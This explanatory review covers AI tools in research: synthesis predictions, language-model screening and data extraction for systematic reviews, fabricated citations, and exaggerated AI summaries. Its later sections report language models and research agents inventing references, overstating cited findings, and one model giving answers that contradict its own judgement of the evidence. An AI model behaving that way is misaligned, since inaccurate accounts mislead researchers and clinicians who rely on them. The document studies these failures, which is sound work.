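Of the six predicted structures that formed, three were clearly new compounds: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. A fourth had a new composition but was only nearly ordered. The other two were already known, although the researchers had tried to screen out known compounds. One was in the ICSD but still labelled "theoretical" in the Materials Project. Counting only the three clearly new compounds, the success rate was 3 of 34, or 9%.

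This rate applies to one quick synthesis method, and some of the failed compounds might form by another route. Success also varies greatly between projects. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 predicted sulfides and selenides.

An existing model that estimates the probability of disorder from a compound's formula alone could have filtered out many of the failures beforehand. It gave a probability above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that formed disordered versions of the prediction, and 20% or less for the three clearly new compounds. But it gave 20% or less for nine of the eleven targets that separated into several compounds, so it would not have filtered those out.

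## Automated screening and data extraction in literature reviews

Screening papers for a systematic review, like screening candidate crystals, involves finding the small share of a long list that is worth keeping. A chemist who tries to make an unstable compound soon discovers the mistake, but a reviewer usually never learns of a relevant paper that the screening tool discarded. Errors in data extraction are also hard to notice, because a wrong number in a table looks like any other number.

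### Which screening errors to count

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a screening tool when few records are relevant. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. A tool that rejects everything is right about 9,900 of them, so it is 99% accurate. A tool that finds 95% of the relevant records (its recall) and rejects 90% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity) is only about 90% accurate, but it is far more useful. It misses 5 relevant studies and cuts the reading by almost 90%, leaving 95 + 990 = 1,085 records for people to read.

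In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) found the same problem when they reanalysed published results from a test of 18 language models on three medical reviews. On one review, gemma:7b had an accuracy of 96% but found none of the 172 relevant papers. In 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review, the model missed more than half of the relevant papers. *PARIS* cites the same test as evidence that language models cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%. A tool can cut the workload and still miss most of the relevant papers, since rejecting every paper would cut the workload by 100%.

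Madeyski and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish four counts for every test: relevant papers kept (TP), relevant papers missed (FN), irrelevant papers kept (FP) and irrelevant papers rejected (TN). Readers can calculate any other measure from these. The most important is lost evidence, the share of relevant papers that the tool missed. For a single overall score they recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect screening and about 0 for guessing:

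MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) treats a missed study and a false alarm as equally serious. A weighted version multiplies the counts of true positives and false negatives by w, the number of times more a relevant paper matters than an irrelevant one. The suggested default for w is 10.

A team may choose a different model depending on which score it uses. The table shows results for four models on a software-engineering review with 9,695 records, of which 515 were relevant.

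| Model | Relevant papers missed | Records left to read | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC (w = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 | 402 | 94.4% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 | 620 | 94.3% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 2,228 | 81.7% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 | 8,103 | 21.5% | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest accuracy but misses 63% of the relevant papers. GPT-4o finds 196 more relevant papers than GPT-4.1 mini, with about 7 extra false positives for each one. GPT-4.1 nano finds only 20 more than GPT-4o, with about 290 extra false positives for each. GPT-4o has the best weighted score and seems the sensible choice. In 12 of 22 reviews, the model with the best weighted score was not the one with the best unweighted score.

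A weight of 10 is less cautious than it sounds when relevant papers are rare. On the same 10,000 records, a tool with 60% recall and 99% specificity would miss 40 studies and leave 159 records to read. With a weight of 10, it scores 0.70, while the tool with 95% recall scores 0.64. The order reverses at a weight of about 15, and at 30 the more sensitive tool scores 0.79 against 0.70. That tool finds 35 more studies but raises 891 more false alarms, or about 25 per extra study, which many medical reviewers would gladly accept. Madeyski and colleagues call 10 conservative because the rankings in their data changed at weights below 7. They also advise teams to consult the people who will rely on the review and to try several weights.

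For a team that wants to use a tool on a new review, they recommend setting a limit on lost evidence in advance, testing the tool on a random sample, and returning to human screening if the tool exceeds the limit. People should also read any record that the model cannot classify. The test takes a lot of manual screening when relevant records are rare. If 1% of records are relevant, a random sample of 500 contains about 5 relevant ones. A tool with a recall of only 55% would still find all 5 about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 5%). To show with 95% confidence that recall exceeds 95%, the tool must find 59 relevant records without a miss. At 1% relevance, that means screening about 5,900 records by hand, more than half of the search. A team updating an old review has less to screen for the test because it already has labelled records.

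Published tests seldom meet these standards. Of 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined, only 7 reported all four counts. Five included claims of saved work, but none of those five assigned a penalty to missed studies. The 29 papers were a convenience sample, though they included every paper from two earlier reviews. Most tests also reuse published reviews that the language model may have read in training, including their lists of selected papers. Only one test avoided this form of data leakage by using reviews published after the model's release.

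Low recall at the title and abstract stage can overstate how many studies a review would lose. In one test, ChatGPT-4 wrongly rejected 16 records at this stage of one review and 35 in another. The original reviewers discarded most of these papers after reading the full text, so the final reviews would have lost only 2 and 4 studies, respectively.

### Otto-SR and its human comparison

The most ambitious claims concern otto-SR, which its developers say reproduced and updated an issue of Cochrane reviews in two days. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues described the system in the preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. The original abstract, which Price (2025) reproduced in *Research Article (preprint)* in June 2025, describes a workflow "from initial search to analysis". Another version lists screening, data extraction and assessing each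 study's risk of bias. A conference abstract by Cao lists only the first two. The narrower descriptions are a better guide to what the team tested.

Otto-SR's reported recall in screening was 96.7% and its specificity was 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for human reviewers working in pairs. In the example with 10,000 records, otto-SR would miss about 3 relevant studies and leave 305 records to read, while the human pairs would miss 18 and leave 270. In data extraction, otto-SR's reported accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 79.7% for humans.

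How impressive this result is depends on how good the human reviewers were. The conference abstract describes them as graduate-level. A pair that misses 18% of relevant studies may be a weak baseline, like the slow solvers in early surrogate papers, but that miss rate may also be normal. Madeyski and colleagues point out that the field lacks good information on how many studies two competent reviewers miss.

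The comparison also depends on who decides which answer is right. *PARIS* describes the human role in otto-SR as "dual review of discrepancies", which suggests that two people recheck items where the answers differ. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes in a human reference table, but it cannot find errors that the tool and the table share. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 items, and both are wrong on 20 of those. Nobody rechecks the 20, so they count as correct, and both sides look 2 percentage points more accurate than they are, although the gap between them stays the same. Reviewers who know which answer came from the machine could also favour one side, which would change the gap.

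The claim that otto-SR did 12 years' work in two days is weaker than the accuracy results. Bann and colleagues explain that the figure assumes one year for each of the issue's 12 reviews. *PARIS* cites a 2020 project in which an experienced team, using conventional software for each stage, finished a complete review in two weeks. At that pace, 12 reviews would take about half a year. Otto-SR would still be far faster, but most of the original gap comes from comparing it with slow practice. The Cochrane reviews were already public, so the concern about data leakage applies to the part of the work that reproduced them, though less to the newer studies that otto-SR added.

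*PARIS* nonetheless places otto-SR among the systems with the strongest evidence for automation, simply because its developers compared it with human reviewers. The results are good evidence that a well-built system can match ordinary human screening in medicine, but weaker evidence for automating a whole review.

### What SciLitBench found at each stage

Zabaleta and Lin released their labels, prompts and model outputs, so other researchers can check their results in detail. They tested 22 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained networks so that anyone can rerun them. To compare prompts they used F₂, a score that combines recall R with precision P, the share of kept records that are relevant, and gives more weight to recall:

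F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R).

Adding a few sentences of instruction to the prompt improved screening substantially. With the basic prompt, the models judged whether a paper used AI to automate any part of a review. Listing what to include raised the average F₂ by 17%, and listing what to exclude as well, such as ordinary reviews about AI in some field, brought the gain to 28.8%. Showing the models examples of correct decisions did not help consistently. For full texts, the average F₂ rose from 0.55 to 0.63 when each example came with a quotation from the paper and a sentence explaining the researcher's decision.

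For screening titles and abstracts, the set-up with perfect recall on the test combined the votes of several models. It cut the number of records people had to read by about 90%, but only 27.5% of the records it kept in the test were relevant. Accepting a recall of 98% would have raised that share to 41% and the reduction in reading to almost 94%.

The models' recall was perfect on the hand-labelled records but not in the rest of the search. The hand-labelled records included only 52 relevant ones, and finding all 52 is compatible with a true recall of 94%. The researchers had also chosen this set-up because of its perfect test score, and choosing that way favours set-ups that were lucky. In the rest of the search, the models found 1,767 relevant records and, judging by the sample of exclusions described earlier, missed about 150. This gives a recall of about 92%, though the true figure could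 be anywhere between about 78% and 99%. Screening therefore lost some of the evidence, but probably only a small share.

Extraction scores fell as the questions left more room for interpretation.

| What the models had to extract | Measure | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Publication year | Accuracy | 0.97 |
| Subject area | Overlap of labels | 0.70 |
| Review stage that the paper automated | Overlap of labels | 0.61 |
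| Computational approach | Overlap of labels | 0.37 |
| Evaluation results | Recall | 0.30 |
| Limitations | Recall | 0.25 |

Overlap is the number of labels that the model and the researchers both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If each picks two labels and they share one, the overlap is only 1/3, so this measure is stricter than it looks. The researchers also had no second person fill in the same fields independently, so some of the low scores for approach may reflect categories on which two people would also disagree.

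In the open-ended fields, the main problem was that models left information out. Of the evaluation results that Llama 3 70B reported, 92% were correct, the highest precision of any model, but it reported only 1.2% of the results that the researchers had recorded. A reviewer who checked each extracted statement against the paper would have found few mistakes and might have trusted a table that was missing nearly all the results.

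Zabaleta and Lin also ran one model through all the stages in sequence on 1,000 papers. Title and abstract screening kept 97.6% of the relevant records. The model extracted every field correctly for only 4 of the 33 papers that reached extraction. A rate this low can arise even when most individual fields are correct, because a model that gets each of six fields right 70% of the time, independently, gets all six right in only about 12% of records (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

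These results come from a single review of a single subject, and stronger proprietary models may well extract more. A plausible reason for the gap between screening and extraction is that a screening tool can keep borderline papers, whereas an extraction tool has to give a specific answer.

### Numbers attached to the wrong finding

A meta-analysis needs complete records that link each number to the comparison it describes. Suppose a paper reports that compassion correlates at −0.4 with burnout and at 0.3 with well-being. A model that records 0.3 for burnout has copied a number that appears in the paper but reversed the direction of the burnout finding.

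Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested how often language models keep such records together. They collected 52 papers from five fields, including studies of compassion and burnout, drought stress in plants, and energy use in hotels. One expert recorded the correct answers by hand. The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL for single facts and for records of increasing length, and scored the answers by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

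| What the models had to extract | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Population studied | 0.35 |
| Cause-and-outcome pair of variables | 0.26 |
| The pair and the statistical method | 0.21 |
| The pair, method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

The models could often find the individual parts, but they combined them wrongly. In about 15.5% of the wrong variable pairs, the model had exactly swapped the predictor and the outcome. Such a swap doesn't affect a correlation, but it does change what a regression slope should be. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 and the outcome rises by 2 for each unit of the predictor, the slope in the other direction is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. A swapped record that still gives 2 is wrong by a factor of 16.

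In another 21.6% of errors on the longer records, the pair of variables was real but the model had attached it to the method, conditions or effect size of a different analysis. This error was most common in papers that used the same variables in several tables. The model also missed a larger share of the results in papers that reported many. Average recall was 0.45 for papers with one to five results and 0.32 for those with more than 30. Tan and D'Souza do not explain how recall could be above zero when F1 on the same task was zero, but they presumably counted partial matches when calculating recall.

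Errors compounded when the models had to count studies. When the researchers asked how many studies had more than 100 participants, the models gave the right count only 20% of the time, although they extracted the underlying sample sizes with an F1 of 0.66. One misclassified study can make the count wrong, and a model that classifies each of ten studies correctly 85% of the time will classify all ten correctly only 20% of the time.

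The models usually scored worse when given all of a field's papers at once than when given one paper at a time. Qwen3-VL's overall score fell from 0.35 to 0.18, and GPT-5.2's from 0.28 to 0.24. Tan and D'Souza put the combined text at about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per field, or roughly 2,000 per paper, which is far too short for full articles. The figure is probably a mistake, but if it is right, the models lacked much of the text.

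The score of zero for complete records may not generalize to every meta-analysis. A record counted as wrong if any part was wrong, and a single expert set the standard. The papers reported associations between variables, whereas clinical trials usually compare a few treatment groups on outcomes named in advance. Trial results may be easier to extract, but a model can still attach a result to the wrong group or outcome.

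### People with and without AI help

Human reviewers also make extraction errors, so a language model's help should be judged against people working without it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues that covered 63 studies. People extracted data correctly 91% of the time with Claude and 89% of the time without it. The difference is small, but it suggests that help from a language model need not lower accuracy when a person remains responsible for each entry.

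The pilot study of TrialMind, the clinical pipeline described at the start, reported a larger benefit. Experts who used it to extract data were 23.5% more accurate and took 63% less time. Earlier tests of models working alone were even smaller in scale. In one, Claude 2 extracted 160 facts from ten trials with 96% accuracy, or about six errors.

Cinar and colleagues ran a much larger test, though without people in the loop. They had language models extract data from 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations that track individual people, then compared the results with a table that a human team had spent about a year producing. GPT-5.0 matched the table 81.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 78.0%. Agreement on individual questions ranged from 32% to 100% and was generally lowest on the more subjective ones. Each model's run cost less than $10.

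The human reviewers worked in pairs, and the two members of a pair gave the same answer 74% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to GPT-5.0's 81.7%, which measures agreement with the final table, after a third person had settled the disputes. If the third person always sided with one of the pair, the average reviewer matched the final table 74% + 26%/2 = 87% of the time. By this rough estimate, a single human reviewer matched the table about 5 percentage points more often than GPT-5.0 did. Some of the model's errors, though, may come from the software that turned the PDF files into text.

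Cinar and colleagues suggest using agreement between the two models to decide what people should check. Where the models disagree, at least one is wrong. Where they agree with each other but not with the human table, the team suspects errors in the table. Those entries are worth checking, but only against the original paper can a reviewer tell whether the table or the models are right. Both models come from OpenAI and may share mistakes, as the interatomic potentials did when they gave the same wrong energy for platinum compounds.

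### How one wrong entry changes a pooled result

A standard meta-analysis weights each study by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the study's result is. Suppose three studies find effects of 0, 0 and 2, each with a standard error of 1. They get equal weight, so the pooled effect is their average, 2/3 ≈ 0.67. Its standard error is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, which gives a 95% interval from −0.46 to 1.80. Because this interval includes zero, the studies together do not establish an effect.

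Papers often report a standard deviation instead, which describes how much individual participants vary. With n participants in a simple average, SE = SD/√n. Suppose that the third study has 100 participants and that an extraction tool enters its standard error of 1 in the column for standard deviations. The analysis program divides by √100 and gets a standard error of 0.1. The study's weight rises from 1 to 100, and the pooled effect becomes

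(1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 100 × 2) / 102 ≈ 1.96.

The new interval runs from 1.77 to 2.15, so a doubtful result now looks certain, even though the tool copied every digit correctly. The opposite mistake, entering the study's standard deviation of 10 as a standard error, almost removes the study from the pooled result. Its weight falls to 0.01, and the pooled effect also falls to 0.01.

The effect of the error depends on the pooling method. The calculation above assumes that all three studies measure the same true effect. A random-effects model instead estimates how much the true effects differ and weights the studies more equally if they differ a lot. With a common version of this method, the wrong entry raises the pooled effect only from 0.67 to 0.91, and the interval stays wide, from about −0.7 to 2.5. This protection works because the falsely precise study disagrees with the others. If all three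 studies had found the same effect, the pooled value would be right, but the interval would be almost six times too narrow.

A simple comparison of standard deviations across the studies would catch this error. If the other two studies are of similar size, their standard deviations are about 10, so an entry of 1 stands out. The comparison would miss a swap between two outcomes measured on the same scale, because both numbers would be plausible.

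Errors can also enter after extraction. *PARIS* reports an audit of two of its own automated reviews, which found that counts had changed as one software agent passed them to the next. Screening errors also affect the pooled result. If a tool missed the third study in the example, the pooled effect would be exactly 0. Random misses mostly make a meta-analysis less precise, but a tool that tends to miss one kind of study shifts the average.

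### Recipes mined from materials papers

Researchers also mine papers for data to train new models. Between 2016 and 2019, the materials scientist Wenhao Sun took part in a project that used software to collect 31,782 recipes for making materials by heating mixed powders and 35,675 for making them in solution. The researchers hoped a model could learn from such recipes how to make new compounds. The A-Lab took its first recipes from a model of this kind.

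Sun, who had helped build both datasets, later examined them with Nicholas David in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights from text-mined literature recipes* (2025). They concluded that models trained on the data would be of limited use for making new materials. They found the data lacking in volume, variety, veracity and velocity (the speed at which new data arrive).

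Some of the faults come from extraction. A program may mistake a starting material for the product, or record the temperature at which a powder dried as the reaction temperature. It may also extract nothing. In the first public version of the powder recipe dataset, the software had turned only about 28% of the relevant paragraphs into a balanced chemical reaction. If it failed more often on compounds with complicated formulas, the dataset would underrepresent those compounds even if every entry were correct. Researchers can measure these faults by rereading a sample of the papers, and better language models should reduce them.

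Better extraction cannot correct a bias in the papers. Chemists tend to reuse familiar ingredients and temperatures, and they rarely publish failures. Suppose they try to make a family of compounds 900 times at 900 °C, where half the attempts succeed, and 100 times at 700 °C, where 80% succeed. If they publish only the successes, the literature contains 450 recipes at 900 °C and 80 at 700 °C. Even if a program extracted every recipe correctly, 85% of them would use 900 °C, and a model trained on them would recommend that temperature although 700 °C succeeds more often.

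Testing the model on recipes held back from training would not reveal the problem, because those recipes come from the same literature. The model would score well for predicting what chemists usually do. Testing a weather surrogate on the reanalysis it was trained on has the same weakness. To find out whether 700 °C is better, someone has to run the experiment or obtain the records of failed attempts.

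Sun and David found the datasets more useful for spotting unusual recipes than for training models. Recipes that went against chemists' expectations led the researchers to new ideas about how materials form, which they then confirmed by experiment. An unusual entry can also be an extraction error, so anyone using a dataset this way has to check the original paper first.

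## Fabricated citations and distorted summaries

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, and when they cite real papers, they often overstate the findings. Both errors now appear in published research. Fabricated citations are easier to count than distorted summaries because researchers can search databases for a title, whereas checking a summary requires reading the paper.

### How a language model invents a reference

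A language model without a search tool writes references as it writes any other text, one word fragment at a time, choosing fragments that are likely to come next. For a famous paper, the training data repeat the title and authors so often that the most likely continuation is usually correct. For an obscure paper, many continuations are about equally likely, and the model may combine a real author, a typical title and a well-known journal into a reference that matches no real paper. Small error rates compound, as they do in data extraction. At 95% accuracy per word, a 12-word title is entirely correct only about 54% of the time.

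In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models for references in 40 areas of computer science. About half of the 331,809 references they collected matched no real title, and the rate ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan. It rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, a year about which the models had seen little or nothing in training. In psychiatry, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that GPT-4o invented 4 of 68 references on major depression but 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder, a less familiar topic.

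A model with a search tool can copy references from records it has found, but it may still cite sources that don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and agents, most from 2025 or earlier. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses these systems cited did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of these pages probably never existed, although the archive misses some real ones.

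These rates are mostly far below those in *GHOSTCITE*, but the two tests used different models and counted different things. Xu and colleagues also ran their models with online search and found no consistent improvement, but they used an outside service whose search setting may not have worked like the developers' own tools. Search probably helps when the model takes its references from the results. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing links, the share of broken links in its answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

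Even with a perfect search tool, the model can make other errors. It may cite a real paper that does not support the claim, or leave out the conditions under which a result holds. It may also find a fabricated citation that another author has already published.

### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for fabricated citations in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, which contained 111 million references. Their method has four steps:

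1. Extract the title from each reference and search for it in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. Use a language model to set aside non-academic sources, such as news articles, and to clean up badly extracted titles. After a second search, 1.54% remained unmatched.
3. Look for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Accept a reference if there is a clear record of the work or if several papers cite the same title.
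4. Compare the share still unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use.

The last step is necessary because many unmatched references are real. When Xu and colleagues checked 2,530 suspicious references from computer science conferences by hand, they found that 1,301 were genuine academic works and another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Zhao and colleagues found that the unmatched share had stayed fairly steady until late 2022. They took this as the ordinary error rate, u₀, and attributed the later excess to language models. In simplified form, if a month's papers contain N references and a share u of them is unmatched, then

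fabricated citations ≈ (u − u₀) × N.

If the share rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, about 300 of every 100,000 references are fabricated, but the calculation doesn't show which ones. The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data for most of the collections.

| Collection | Papers checked | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated citations that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
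| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (mainly social science and law preprints) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team estimated 146,932 fabricated citations for all of 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team checked a 10% sample and apparently scaled up the result.

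Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative because it counts only invented titles. A real title with invented authors passes, and step 3 can accept a fabricated title once several papers have cited it. The estimate could also be too high, because anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022, such as more citations of very recent work that databases do not yet list, would look like fabrication. But fabrication rates were higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. This supports the team's view that language models caused much of the rise.

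The false references are spread thinly over many papers. The share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A typical affected paper therefore has a mostly genuine reference list, which makes a false entry easy to miss.

### Why the *Lancet* count is so much smaller

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues identified individual fabricated references in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that their program compared each cited title with the title in the database record that the reference's identifier pointed to. If the titles did not match, the program filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the cited title. It counted the reference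 as fabricated only if none of the databases had it.

The program found 4,046 fabricated references, in 2,810 papers, among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and during the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. The program's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the references it found may be false alarms. According to Practical Neurology, the team did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references the program missed.

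Zhao and colleagues' total is an estimate of one year's fabrications in four collections, while Topaz and colleagues' total counts confirmed cases in one collection over about three years. But the results differ widely even within PubMed Central. The *Lancet* team's rate for the end of 2025 was 51.3 per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of references at about 39 checked references per paper. That is about a twentieth of the 0.27% in the table.

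The reliance on identifiers probably explains much of this gap. According to HealthDay (2026), the *Lancet* team checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so the program could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. In the psychiatry test, for example, GPT-4o gave 33 of its invented references a DOI, another common type of identifier, and 21 of these DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. For the excluded references to account for the whole gap, about 1.1% of them would have to be fabricated, which is plausible.

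The *Lancet* count is therefore best read as a minimum, and the larger figure as a rough estimate of the total. Neither number shows that a language model wrote any particular reference. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, point out that the false references in the *Lancet* study could also come from deliberate manipulation or paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers.

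Smaller studies that included manual checks also found an increase. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed 3 fabricated references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 1.61% of papers at eight computer science conferences in 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% from 2020 to 2024. Their count includes real papers cited with seriously wrong titles, and the earlier figure shows that authors made such mistakes before language models were common.

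### How false references persist

Fabricated citations usually get past moderators, reviewers and editors. Zhao and colleagues analysed 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of submitted fabricated citations still appeared on the site. Moderators do not set out to check reference lists, so these figures do not measure how well they could do so.

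Journals removed few of the rest. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, where 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained. This figure may be somewhat too high, because some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, and editors have no reason to remove those. Publishers correct articles even less often after publication. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* study, although many of these were recent.

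The survey in *GHOSTCITE* suggests why so many fabricated citations get through. Of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they pasted in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

Of the 30 reviewers, 23 (77%) did not check thoroughly, but with so small a sample, the true share among similar reviewers could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Xu and colleagues recruited people through social media and email, and those who replied may care more about citations than most. Researchers may also exaggerate how careful they are. In total, 86.7% said they verified their references, which is hard to reconcile with the 41.5% who pasted entries unchecked.

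Copying spreads errors. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix, a well-known machine-learning paper, in 16 conference papers. They traced it to the "cite" button on the website OpenReview, so a language model need not have been involved. Fabricated works can spread similarly. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and are listed only because other papers cite them. An author who looks up such a title may find an entry and conclude that the paper exists.

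Retracted papers are a related danger because they exist and pass any check of their titles. Their text often stays online after the journal withdraws them, and a language model that learned from an earlier copy may cite them without a warning. Systematic reviews also cite unreliable papers. In a group of 299 reviews, *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* found 17 that cited paper-mill articles three or more times, including one that cited 13 retracted articles. These figures don't measure how often AI research tools rely on retracted papers. A tool could avoid most retracted papers by checking each paper's current status before using it.

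### Whether the conclusions suffer

A fabricated citation is good evidence that nobody checked that reference, but it does not show that the paper's findings are wrong. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). He thought many of these were honest mistakes by authors who had not checked an AI tool's output. However, in one paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

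Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised the *Lancet* study for not separating references that are critical to a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. The statement that diabetes is common is true even if the paper cited for it is invented, and a real source is easy to find. But if an invented paper is the only evidence that a dose is safe, the reader has no reason to believe the claim. Both studies counted references without tracing their effects, so neither shows how many scientific conclusions are wrong because of invented ones.

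A meta-analysis has some protection against fabricated citations, because reviewers need each study's results and cannot get them from a paper that does not exist. Review articles that summarise the literature in prose do not require those results. In the *Lancet* study, 16.7 review articles per 10,000 had a fabricated reference, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. The University of Eastern Finland says that some fabricated references already appear in systematic reviews, but these could be in the introductions rather than the pooled results.

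Hosseini considers AI-generated citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete a bigger problem than fabricated ones.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A summary can cite the right paper and still exaggerate its findings. Suppose a trial reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 60% of 120 adults with diabetes. The summary "the drug lowers blood pressure" omits the patient group and the percentage, and presents a past result as a general fact. The summary "doctors should prescribe the drug" also adds a recommendation.

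Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for these changes in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. They counted a conclusion as general if it left out the numbers or the group studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts and how many of their summaries contained at least one general conclusion.

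| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the result worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user who adds such an instruction may therefore place more trust in a less reliable summary.

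Peters and Chin-Yee also compared language models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. Because this is a ratio of odds, the ratio of probabilities is smaller. For example, if 25% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, about 62% of the models' summaries would have, which is about 2.5 times the experts' share.

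Some of these changes are harmless. For example, "Aspirin reduces fever" is true, even though it is in the present tense and leaves out the numbers. The test counts any summary that is broader than the original, including true ones, so the counts overstate the number of misleading summaries. The counts still show that readers cannot rely on many of these models to preserve the limits of a finding.

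Newer systems still have the problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write reports. For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and counter-evidence. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (fits the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). In one case, a report called a newer type of image generator more promising than an established one. A paper it cited reported that people preferred the newer type's images, but the paper's results also showed that the newer type scored lower on an automatic test.

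On the largest set of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, the level the researchers treat as materially misleading, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The shares scoring 4 or 5, the most serious cases, were 2%, 4% and 35%. These levels depend heavily on how much qualification the scoring model requires in a sentence, and a program told to look for limits will find some for almost any broad claim. The differences between systems are more informative, because the scoring was the same for all of them.

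One likely cause is that the systems do not read everything they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and the researchers found that working with the full documents can reduce exaggeration. But Luna's conclusions were among the least exaggerated in the test, so how many of its cited pages a system opens does not explain the differences between systems.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found that a model can judge the evidence correctly and still report it badly. Zyskind asked models whether earlier work had studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. When GPT-6 Astra only had to make that judgement, it correctly rated 98% of the questions as unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said this plainly for only 8% and made the rest sound partly studied. All six leading systems had gaps of 30 to 90 percentage points between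 their judgements and their answers. Across 22 models that received identical papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps.

Zyskind narrowed the gap by splitting the task. A program prompted the model for its judgement, had it check the cited papers separately, and then built a fixed answer from the results. With this method, Astra's answers clearly stated in 95% of cases that a question was open.

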